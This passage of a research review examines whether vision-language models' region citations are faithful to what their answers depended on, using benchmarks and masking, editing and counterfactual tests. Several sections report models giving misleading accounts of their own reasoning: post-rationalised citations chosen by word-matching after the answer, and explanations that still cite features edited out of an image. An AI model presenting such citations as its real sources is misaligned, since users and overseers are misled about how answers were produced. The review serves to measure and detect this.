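Here $a$ is the score for the answer, $e_{rel}$ for the relevance of the regions and $e_{cov}$ for how completely they cover the evidence, each from 0 to 5. A perfect answer with evidence scores of 4 and 3 gets 0.7 overall. The answer and evidence parts are multiplied, so a completely wrong answer gets 0 even if its evidence is good.

Training raised strict accuracy from 22.4% to 33.8% and recall from 39.9% to 51.3%. But the trained model also cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, which gives readers about twice as many places to check. The share of citations that matched labelled evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%, and when the researchers cut the model's citations to the earlier number, the gain in recall disappeared. However, the judge rated the larger sets of citations as more relevant, so many of the extra regions may be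 useful but unlabelled evidence.

### Boxes during reasoning, attention and types of support

Other systems keep the coordinates but change when the model writes them. *Look as You Think* (2026) has the model predict boxes step by step as it reasons, and trains it with reinforcement learning similar to the overlap-reward training used for photographs. As Liu and colleagues point out, its developers trained and tested it on a few candidate pages at a time, so it has not been tested on searching through forty pages, as CiteVQA requires.

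*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) finds the source of an answer from a model's attention weights instead of asking the model to write a citation. It gives the model the document, the question and a finished answer, and records the attention weights as the model processes them. To choose which attention heads to use, the researchers took 90 examples with known evidence, replaced the evidence with material from another document, and measured how much each head's attention to that position changed. The method averages the attention of the heads that changed most and cites every stretch of text or image whose score passes a threshold.

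On 608 test questions, this method beat every approach that prompted the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for citations, by a reported margin of more than 20%. It also took 2.2 seconds per question instead of 15.7. But it cites whole images, so it can't direct a reader to one bar of a chart. The replacement test shows that a head's attention responds to the evidence, but it doesn't show that the answer does. Since the method takes the answer as input, it can produce a source for an answer that came from another model or a person.

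A reader can't tell from a box alone how to check a claim. Wei and colleagues address this with VisProve, a system that labels each cited region with one of three relations. "Quotation" means the region states the information directly, "Compression" means the answer condenses it, and "Inference" means the reader must compare, calculate or reason. In the contract example, the rate of $170 would be a quotation from the price table, and the average rate over five years would be an inference.

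To train and test the system, the researchers built ReViE, a set of 3,941 questions about complete scientific papers, with 8,523 labelled regions. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to write answers, boxes and relations as text, then froze it and added two small modules. As the model writes, one module estimates which part of which page is relevant and collects that area's image features, while the other estimates the relation. Their combined output adjusts the model's internal state by at most 3% before it chooses the next token.

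The modules raised the score for naming the right section from 46.0 to 53.2, but the page score rose only from 75.0 to 75.7. The strictest score, which requires the right page, section, region and relation, rose from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 100. Finding a sentence-sized region in a full paper is far harder than labeling its relation. On questions where VisProve had cited exactly the right pages, it scored 9.7 for finding the regions and 9.2 when the relation also had to match. Relations are fairly easy to guess, since 77% of the regions in ReViE are quotations. Until systems can find the regions, readers will seldom see the right relation next to the right evidence.

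### DocAttriBench and its masking rule

*DocAttriBench* (September 2026) is much larger than CiteVQA, with 295,554 questions about 237,418 document images, but each question concerns a single page. Its developers took the questions from eight existing datasets and had a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, find the evidence or check an existing label. A layout program first divides the page into elements. The pipeline then masks one element at a time and measures how much less likely the known answer becomes. The measure is the rise in log-perplexity:

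$$\log \rho_I = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_{<i}, I), \qquad \Delta_Q = \log \rho_{I_Q} - \log \rho_I$$

Here $I$ is the full page, $I_Q$ is the page with element $Q$ masked, and $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose each answer token has a probability of 0.8 with the full page and 0.4 with the price table masked. The table then scores $\log(0.8/0.4)$, or 0.69. If masking the page footer lowers the probability only to 0.78, the footer scores 0.03.

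The element with the highest score becomes the evidence if it scores at least 0.1 and at least 0.1 more than the second-best element. The first condition is easy to meet, since a fall in probability from 0.8 to about 0.72 is enough. If an example already had a labelled region, the pipeline only checks that this region passes the threshold. About four in five test questions come from datasets with such labels.

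To check the labels, three annotators marked every valid region in 100 random examples from each source. On DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, 98.9% of the labels that survived the filter matched a region the annotators had marked. The figure fell to 88.0% when examples with a hallucinated answer also counted as wrong. By this stricter count, it was 74.6% on LongDocURL, which draws on long documents.

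The team also checked whether the labels hold for a model they had not used to create them. Masking the labelled element roughly halved the average probability that InternVL2.5-8B assigned to each answer token. Masking a random area of the same size lowered it by about 16%, and masking everything except the labelled element raised it slightly. The labelled elements therefore usually matter to more than one model, although in 11% of cases masking them did not make the answer less likely.

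**Results without training.** None of the fifteen general-purpose models cited its source well. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered about 64% of the questions correctly, and its boxes had an average F1 of 40 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It got both the answer and the boxes right on about a quarter of the questions, while no other model did so on more than a tenth. When Qwen3-VL-32B was given the correct answer and only had to locate the evidence, its box score rose to just 47, so most of its box errors were not caused by not knowing the answer.

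**Results after training.** Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set made a large difference to the boxes. These are averages over the seven sources in the test set, in percent:

| Model | Answers right, before and after | Box F1, before and after | Both right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 → 61.5 | 9.5 → 59.4 | 3.4 → 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 → 58.5 | 14.9 → 65.6 | 8.2 → 37.0 |
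| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.2 → 56.1 | 8.9 → 63.9 | 6.1 → 33.4 |

The paper's own averages for "both right" before training differ from these by about a point. VISA, which had been trained on other data for the same task, got both right on about 24%.

Training taught the models to cite but did not improve their answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's box score more than quadrupled, while its share of right answers fell by one percentage point. If right answers and right boxes were unrelated, about 38% of its responses would have both, and 37% did. A correct box is therefore almost no evidence that the answer beside it is correct, as was also the case for the models tested on photographs.

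Some of the improvement may also come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as how large a region each source usually marks, because four of the seven test sources also supplied training examples. Some must also come from learning to locate evidence, since Qwen3-VL-8B reached a box score of 69 on LongDocURL, which supplied no training examples. It reached only 37 on web pages from VisualWebBench, which was also used only for testing.

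### When the labels come from what a model needed

Both benchmarks rely on what a labelling model needed to produce the answer. CiteVQA uses this to choose the crucial evidence, and *DocAttriBench* uses it either to choose a region or to check one that the source dataset had already labelled. This tests whether the model depends on a region, which can differ from whether the region supports the answer for a reader, although the human checks suggest that the two usually agree. In the contract example, the paper lists only the price table as crucial evidence, although the full answer also states that the contract allows up to five extensions. The table has five yearly columns, so a model can probably infer the number of extensions without the extension clause. A manager relying on the answer would also want to see that clause.

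The rule also works poorly when evidence is repeated. Suppose a report gives its revenue in both the summary and a table. A model can still answer from either one when the other is masked. Neither element is crucial in CiteVQA if both are in the evidence package, and neither gets a high score in *DocAttriBench*. Such questions mostly drop out of both benchmarks, so the benchmarks don't test whether a model would cite the audited table or the looser summary, or what it would do if the two figures disagreed.

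CiteVQA removes only some of these cases, because it masks elements in the evidence package, not in the whole document. If the agent collected the table but overlooked the summary, the table becomes crucial evidence. A model that cites the summary then has a recall of zero and can pass only if the judge accepts the summary as a source.

The benchmarks differ in how they handle answers that need several regions. CiteVQA keeps these questions as long as at least one region is indispensable, and 423 of its questions need evidence from more than one document. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview passed the strict test on 71.6% of those 423, compared with 79.7% of the questions that come with several documents but only one relevant document. DocAttriBench drops examples with several labelled boxes. Where it chooses the region itself, it also drops examples in which the two best elements have similar scores.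 A high score on DocAttriBench therefore doesn't show that a model could cite both paragraphs needed for a comparison.

Neither includes claims whose evidence is spread across a document. A claim that a chairman's letter is pessimistic may rest on ten sentences, no single one of which is necessary. A claim that a contract contains no penalty clause rests on the whole contract, so masking one paragraph would make no difference. Models' scores on such questions are hard to predict, because they would have more chances to cite a good source when evidence is repeated, but also more to miss when it is scattered.

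## What it would mean for an answer to depend on the cited region

In the contract example, the model answers "$170" and cites the price table that contains this rate. A reader might reason as follows:

1. The cited table contains the evidence.
2. The evidence is enough to establish the answer.
3. The answer is correct.
4. Therefore, the model got its answer from the table.

The argument fails because the premises describe the page and the answer, while the conclusion is about how the model produced the answer. All three premises can be true even if the model never used the table. It could have relied on prior knowledge, another region, or the wording of the question.

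A model can use prior knowledge to say that a rabbit has two ears without counting them. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary images and versions edited to make such answers wrong, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. On average, the models answered 91.6% of the questions correctly for the ordinary images but only 49.5% for the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On the edited images, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual number. A model that says "two" for a rabbit with four ears would probably also say "two" for an ordinary rabbit, and a box around the ears would then look like the source of the answer even if the model hadn't counted them.

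Prior knowledge doesn't always override what the image shows. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) changed the usual colours of objects and found that every model it tested was over 80% accurate when asked for the colour of the object shown. Counting familiar parts may be harder than naming colours.

The model might get its answer from a region other than the one it cites. For example, it might read $170 in a summary on page 3 but cite the table on page 12. In a photograph, it might get an umbrella's colour from a reflection in a shop window but cite the umbrella itself.

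The wording of a question can suggest its answer. A model asked "Why is the woman holding an umbrella?" may answer "because it is raining" even if it can't see the rain.

Replacing the whole image with a black one would reveal an answer based on the question's wording, but it could miss one based on prior knowledge. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the results hardly changed. The models apparently recognised the parrot in the picture and recalled the usual number of the parts they were supposed to count, so they needed the image but not those parts of it.

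### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning that people find it convincing, from its faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending, because the judge would mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

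Researchers can test whether a region citation meets the narrower requirement that the answer depended on the region. A citation that meets it is faithful in this limited sense, although it may reveal little about how the model used the region.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since they don't know how the model reasoned. For the same reason, the authors reject tests based on human labels, which reflect what people think a model should have used. If a model answers a question about the boy's umbrella by looking at the woman's, a faithful citation would mark the woman's umbrella, but a score based on overlap with the human label would count that box as wrong.

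An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the system's reasoning.

They also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and call for measuring how faithful an explanation is. Researchers still have no agreed way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

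### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used measures of degree come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight part of a text as the reason for their output. Both measures compare the probability of the model's original answer before and after removing text:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

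Here $x$ is the full input, $r$ is the highlighted part, $j$ is the model's original answer, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. To apply the formulas to images, let $x$ be the full image and $r$ the cited region. Measuring comprehensiveness then requires masking the region, and measuring sufficiency requires masking everything else. The question stays the same in both cases.

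Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.90 with the full photograph, 0.30 with the woman and her umbrella masked, and 0.85 with only that region visible. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, so the region mattered a great deal. Sufficiency is 0.05, and a low score is good here because it means the model needed almost nothing outside the region. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean the model became more confident without the region.

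Sufficiency is misleading on its own. A model that answers "red" for every umbrella might give probabilities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89 in the same three conditions. Its sufficiency score of 0.01 is better than the first model's, but its comprehensiveness score is also 0.01, which shows that it barely used the region.

A region can also be sufficient in this sense for a model but not for a reader, for example, when the model needs only the red canopy.

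DeYoung and colleagues' results show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. On film reviews, they compared words chosen by attention weights with words chosen by LIME, which repeatedly removes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effects. The attention weights agreed better with the words people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280. But removing the words LIME ranked highly affected the model more, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.

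### A price that appears twice

Suppose the contract lists the $170 rate in both the price table and a summary, and the model cites the table. Masking gives these results:

| Masked region | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | $170 |
| Table | $170 |
| Summary | $170 |
| Table and summary | "The document does not give a rate" |

The last row suggests that the answer came from the document rather than from prior knowledge. But the results fit at least three accounts of what happened on the original page:

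- The model read the table, and used the summary only when the table was missing.
- The model read the summary, then cited the table because it contained the same number.
- The model combined information from both.

Most people would call the citation faithful in the first case and unfaithful in the second, but masking can't distinguish them. Keeping only one copy of the price doesn't help, because the model can answer from either. The citation after masking is also uninformative, because a model that cites the summary once the table is masked may have switched to another source or may have found another place that matches its answer.

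Under a strict definition of dependence, neither a table citation nor a summary citation is faithful, even if the model read the region it cited. Treating the two copies as a set makes more sense. The answer depended on the set, and the model cited one member, but masking can't show whether the model used that member.

A necessity test is more informative when the answer changes. If masking the table changes the answer, and the change isn't an artifact of the mask itself, the answer depended on the table. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the table, or it may have found the same content elsewhere. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy give the same two readings for their masking tests on video.

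The case also violates an assumption behind scores for single regions. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that erasure tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. Here, the table and the summary could each have a comprehensiveness of 0, while the pair has a score of 0.8. The opposite happens when a question compares the rates for two employees. Masking either rate or both could lower the probability of the answer by 0.8, so the separate effects would add up to twice the joint effect.

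Changing the price in the table to $190 could show which copy the model follows. But the edited document would contradict itself, so the result might reflect how the model resolves conflicts, which it didn't have to do on the original page.

### What else a mask changes

Even when the evidence appears only once in an image, a changed answer may have more than one cause. Removing an umbrella from a photograph, unlike deleting a word from a sentence, requires filling the gap with other pixels, and those pixels may also affect the answer.

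Blacking out a region may change a model's answer because of the black area itself, not because the model needed what was there. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", and often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. The predictions of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of squares, were much more stable when the researchers deleted squares from its input entirely. Most vision-language models also process images in squares, but this result doesn't show that they are equally stable when researchers black out pixels.

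Unfamiliar images also make the scores harder to interpret. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that, on such inputs, scores partly reflect the model's built-in tendencies and the random seed used in training. The mask did change the answer, but this may be weak evidence of what the model relies on in ordinary images.

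The colour and shape of the mask can also affect a model's prediction. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) treats the missing content, the mask's colour and its outline as separate influences. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that a mask's shape alone can reveal the object's class. For example, an umbrella-shaped hole still suggests an umbrella. A rectangular mask hides the object's outline, but a tall, narrow one may still suggest a standing person.

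A rectangle also removes context. A box around the woman's umbrella may cover her hand and part of her coat, so the model may change its answer because it can no longer tell whose umbrella the question is about. But the surroundings can also reveal what the rectangle hides. A raised arm below a black rectangle on a rainy street suggests an umbrella, so a model may still say that the woman is holding one.

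Sufficiency tests have a similar problem, because the region itself can reveal the rest of the object. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised average accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 percentage points. The models still often gave the usual number, and the researchers note that the shape of a leg or feather can suggest a bird even when the rest is blurred.

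A size-matched control masks an equal area elsewhere in the image. If masking the cited region changes 12% of correct answers and the control changes 9%, only the difference of 3 percentage points is evidence that the region's content mattered. The control must also have the same shape as the region. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), masking scattered pixels at random damages predictions quickly, so it would be an unfair comparison for masking a single box.

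The control deals with only some of the obstacles:

| Obstacle | Does a size-matched control remove it? |
|---|---|
| A black area makes the image look unnatural | Mostly, if the shape and fill are the same |
| The mask hides nearby context as well as the object | No |
| The surroundings reveal the missing object | No |
| The same evidence appears elsewhere | No |
| The region contains an object and the control covers background | Only if the control covers another object |

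### Early tests of visual question answering

Researchers were testing whether answers depended on the right region before today's vision-language models existed. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to make answers more sensitive to regions that people considered relevant. Both greatly improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test questions. A model that has learned to answer "red" to every question about colour does badly on it, so the improvement seemed to show that the models had started using the right regions.

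Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by training the same model on the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the relevance scores, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions. In two others, they assigned the scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test set, averaged over five runs:

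| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training on irrelevant or random regions worked as well as training on relevant ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gains therefore didn't come from using the right region. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had made the model rely less on which answer usually goes with which question. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. A method that used no regions and penalised every answer on 1% of the training data reached 48.9% on the test set.

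Training on relevant regions improved which regions influenced the models' answers, but not by enough. Among correct answers, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant regions 70% of the time for HINT and 80% for SCR. The other versions did worse.

A later study suggests that such training helps more when the input includes the information needed to answer. These older systems received a list of objects from a detector instead of the whole image. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the list contained everything needed for the answer in only 30% of their training questions. They added the missing information during training and matched objects by content as well as position. The VisFIS training method then raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% on test questions with unfamiliar answer patterns and complete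 information. With the original, incomplete training data, it raised accuracy only from 55.9% to 57.6%. The study used different datasets, so it doesn't overturn the explanation for the gains on VQA-CPv2, but it shows that missing input can hide much of the benefit of such training.

### Removing relevant and irrelevant objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested dependence directly. They ran each model three times on the same question, with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. Their measure, FPVG, combines a sufficiency test and a necessity test for each question:

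$$\text{FPVG} = 1 \text{ if } a_{all} = a_{rel} \text{ and } a_{all} \neq a_{irrel}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$a_{all}$, $a_{rel}$ and $a_{irrel}$ are the model's answers in the three runs. A model passes if it keeps its answer when it has only the relevant objects and changes it when they are missing. A model can pass with a wrong answer, because the test measures what the answer depends on, not whether it is correct. Combining the two conditions matters because Reich and colleagues found many questions on which a model did well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, as would happen if it ignored the image.

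These are the results for five systems, with the last column calculated from the published figures:

| System | Correct with all objects | Correct with only irrelevant objects | Passed FPVG | Correct answers that failed FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2% | 44.3% | 22.6% | 74% |
| UpDn | 58.0% | 44.3% | 25.4% | 73% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0% | 50.2% | 26.4% | 71% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0% | 43.3% | 32.6% | 66% |
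| VLR | 57.4% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 57% |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate system, but it answered half the questions correctly without the relevant objects. VLR, which follows explicit reasoning steps, passed more often despite being much less accurate. A correct answer was therefore weak evidence that a system had relied on those objects.

UpDn's answers were also more reliable when they depended on the relevant objects. On another set of questions with the usual answer patterns, UpDn gave 1.35 correct answers for every wrong one when it passed FPVG, and 1.11 when it failed. When the answer patterns changed, the ratios fell to 0.77 and 0.43, with the larger drop among answers that failed FPVG.

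Removing entries from a list of objects avoids leaving black rectangles, but FPVG can fail a model unfairly. A yes-or-no answer may stay the same by chance when the relevant objects are missing. An answer may also stay the same because other objects provide the same evidence. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a football player's jersey, where the labels mark one player but teammates in the same jersey remain visible. FPVG also uses the dataset's program-generated labels to determine which objects are relevant, so it doesn't test whether a model depended on the region it cited.

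### Text citations chosen after the fact

Research on text citations comes closer to that question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite their sources. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model could answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany using only its training, then find a document that agrees. The citation would be correct but "post-rationalised", meaning that it was chosen to fit an existing answer.

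To look for this behaviour, they tested Command R+, a language model built to answer with citations:

1. The model answered questions from a set of retrieved passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage without any supporting context.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

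When the new answer contained the same phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The model therefore seems to choose some citations by matching words.

In a test by Wallat and colleagues, the model cited a planted phrase 57% of the time under the most favourable condition. They describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which overstates the result because the figure doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised. They also acknowledge that the test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

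The distinction between a correct citation and a faithful one also applies to image regions. The word-matching result is most relevant to documents, where a model could answer from memory and then cite any table that contains the right number. A detector that searches a photograph for "red umbrella" after the model has answered works similarly. But the percentages don't apply to images, because they come from one text model answering factual questions, many of which it could probably answer from memory. A model can't remember the colour of a stranger's umbrella, but it can guess "red" and then find a red umbrella to cite.

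## Tests that remove or change the cited region

A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on the image region it cited by blacking out that region and seeing whether the answer changes. This is a more direct test than the planted phrases that Wallat and colleagues used for text. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy built such a test for models that answer questions about videos. It needs no human labels because it masks the regions that the model cited.

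### Blacking out the model's own citations

They trained small models, with two to three billion parameters, to reason in steps. Each step has a short sub-question, an answer to it, a time span and a box. The model sees 16 frames of a video and usually judges one answer option at a time, replying "yes" or "no". The test has three runs:

1. The model answers from the original frames, and a program records every box it cites.
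2. The program blacks out those boxes on the cited frames, and the model answers again.
3. The program instead blacks out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames, and the model answers a third time.

The flip rate of a mask is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The cite gap is the difference between two flip rates:

$$\text{cite gap} = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{random}}$$

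The random boxes are the size-matched control.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used two datasets. CLEVRER consists of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and NExT-QA has real videos with questions such as what a baby does as a dog walks away. They pooled the results of five models on each dataset. The table also includes a test that masks the named person or thing on every frame, which they ran on two models:

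| Dataset and mask | Flip rate | Flip rate of control | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named entity on every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |

The published gaps were calculated from unrounded rates, so some differ slightly from what subtracting the published rates gives. The set of five models differs between the two datasets, but the contrast also appears in a single model trained on both kinds of video, which had a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

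Checking where the boxes were would not have revealed this difference. On CLEVRER, 76% to 78% of the boxes from models trained on its videos had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated object. NExT-QA has no annotated boxes, so the researchers used Grounding DINO to find each named entity again. Between 60% and 62% of the cited boxes matched the detector's box, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes.

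The NExT-QA check is fairly lenient, because its detector is from the same family as the one that drew the training boxes. A person who inspected 301 steps found the box on the named entity in only 52% of them. Misplaced boxes could explain some of the small gap, but probably not much, because the gap was still between −0.1 and 1.1 points on items where every cited box matched the detector.

The positive gaps on CLEVRER may partly reflect its sparse scenes. A random box mostly covers background, and masking any object might do more damage than masking background. One model trained only on NExT-QA had a gap of 3.0 points even though just 15% of its CLEVRER boxes matched the named object. When the random box happened to land on another object, that model's gap fell to 0.7 points, which chance could explain. The gap remained between 3.4 and 8.3 points for the four models trained on CLEVRER,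 so their answers did depend more on the cited objects than on other objects.

Even so, writing the citation may not have caused the dependence. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had no training on these step-by-step answers, also lost more correct answers, by 6.3 points, when the researchers masked the annotated evidence than when they masked random boxes. A positive cite gap shows that a model's boxes mark pixels its answers depend on, but the model might have depended on them just as much without citing anything.

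### Why masking did so little on real videos

Masking a box on two frames of a real video hides very little, because the same entity usually appears on the other frames. In NExT-QA, the entities that models named were visible on 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a citation typically covered two. The same problem arises when a price appears twice in a contract and only one copy is masked.

The entity-track test removes this redundancy. A detector finds each entity named in the model's reasoning on all 16 frames, and the test blacks out every detection along with the cited boxes. The control masks boxes of the same sizes that avoid the entity. The gap between the two conditions is 4.7 points, close to the gap for cited boxes on CLEVRER.

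The effect is hard to see on most items because four out of five options are wrong and models rarely flip a correct "no". On the options the models had correctly accepted, masking the entity flipped 18.0% of answers, while the control flipped 7.6%. Even on those options, the cite gap for single boxes was only 0.7 points.

The researchers also checked whether the control was too harsh. Boxes in NExT-QA are large, so the random boxes covered 38% to 40% of the cited area on average, which shrinks the gap. But the gap was at most 0.6 points even when the random boxes missed the cited area completely. The gap also can't exceed the flip rate of the cited boxes, which was only 2.3%.

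The models may have used the cited boxes but found the same content elsewhere when those boxes were blacked out. After the masking, they cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps and moved to another box on the same frame in 67% to 74%, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say fits this explanation. However, citations also moved when random boxes were masked instead. The models then kept their answers on 96% to 98% of items but repeated the original box in only 52% to 55% of steps. Some of the movement after masking the cited boxes may therefore come from unstable citations rather than from the models finding the same content elsewhere.

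The training also makes a small cite gap unsurprising. A larger model wrote the NExT-QA reasoning steps after seeing the correct answer. The researchers then attached the same steps to a "yes" item for the correct option and a "no" item for a wrong one, so a model could not use the steps to determine which reply to give. In a sample of 100 of these training examples, 92 only located and described things. The result therefore shows that well-placed boxes can have almost no bearing on the answer, but it does not show how often this happens.

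It is unknown how far the numbers apply to other models. The study covers no released model that cites regions in video, and it never keeps only the cited boxes, so it doesn't test whether they are sufficient for the answer. Masking a cited box may well have a larger effect in a photograph, because the model has no other frames to use.

### Masking the object in the question

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) masked the object named in the question rather than a region the model cited. They started from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and kept only photographs that contain the object. A detector found the object and a segmentation program outlined it. They then made three altered versions of each image. In one they blacked out the object's exact shape, in another they blacked out its whole bounding box, and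 in the third they used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated.

The table shows how often seven open models said that the object was there:

| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
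| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

All seven models depended on the object to some extent, but most still answered "yes" more than half the time when a black box covered it. A "yes" can be a reasonable guess, because the surroundings may reveal the object. The shape of the mask may also reveal it, which could partly explain why blacking out only the outline had less effect.

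Replacing the object makes that guess much harder to justify, because the image shows something else there. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time with the box blacked out but only 34% with the object replaced. Judged by the black boxes alone, it would appear to be the model that depended least on the object. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell only from 71% to 63%. Ideally the figures in the last column would all be zero, although "yes" would still be correct if the photograph contained a second object of the same kind that the editor had left unchanged.

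A model that has lost its evidence can also guess and happen to give the same answer. Lan and colleagues tested for this by adding "unknown" as a third option. With three quarters of the image black, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. Two of the models chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly random noise, so they could use the option but rarely did when the image was mostly black.

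Flip rates also don't measure partial dependence, so Lan and colleagues measured the margin $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. If masking lowers the probability of "yes" from 98% to 60%, the answer stays the same but the margin falls from 3.9 to 0.4. Margins fell under all three alterations, though on average they stayed well above those for a missing image. They conclude that the surrounding scene provides much of the support for "yes". Their main comparison has no size-matched control, so part of each drop may be due to the black area itself.

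### Editing the reasons that a model gives

Models often explain an answer in words without drawing a box. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, test such explanations by changing what they mention:

1. The model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
2. A language model lists the visible features that the explanation gives as reasons.
3. An image editor changes one of those features, and a program checks that the change is mostly in the right place.
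4. The model answers and explains again. A language model acting as judge decides whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the edited image.

In one example, a model based its answer on the strings of a racket. The editor replaced them with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

Removing a cited region doesn't always have to change the answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still answer "car" after the headlights are removed. Its new explanation fails only if it still mentions the headlights. An edit therefore counts as a success when the answer and explanation both fit the edited image.

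Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 pairs of images and questions about everyday scenes, driving and three-dimensional space. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest overall, at 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored 0.44 to 0.57. After a single edit to the image, the models' answers fitted the new image 58% to 71% of the time, and their explanations did so 46% to 62% of the time. The models therefore sometimes corrected an answer while still citing something that was no longer there.

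The automatic judge seems reliable enough for such comparisons. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge agreed with them on 83 of those 88. But the exact scores depend on the setup. When GPT-5.2 listed the features and judged the results, Gemini's score fell to 0.54.

A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the racket by its strings in the original image and then failed to notice the edit. In that case, its first explanation was accurate. The program that checks the edits also allows changes to almost 30% of the image outside the target area, so the model could be responding to an accidental change there.

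Tests that edit only what an explanation mentions can't reveal evidence it leaves out. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead uses a separate model to pick a small object in the image, whatever the explanation says, and an editor to remove it. The test then measures how much the answer probabilities shift and checks whether the explanations mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what matters to the answer, they should mention objects more often when removing them causes large shifts.

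The size of a shift is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If "blue" falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and "red" rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the shift is 0.2. Across eight open models and about 5,300 pairs of images, the correlation between shifts and mentions was positive but weak:

| Dataset | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
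| A-OKVQA | 0.30 | 0.20 |
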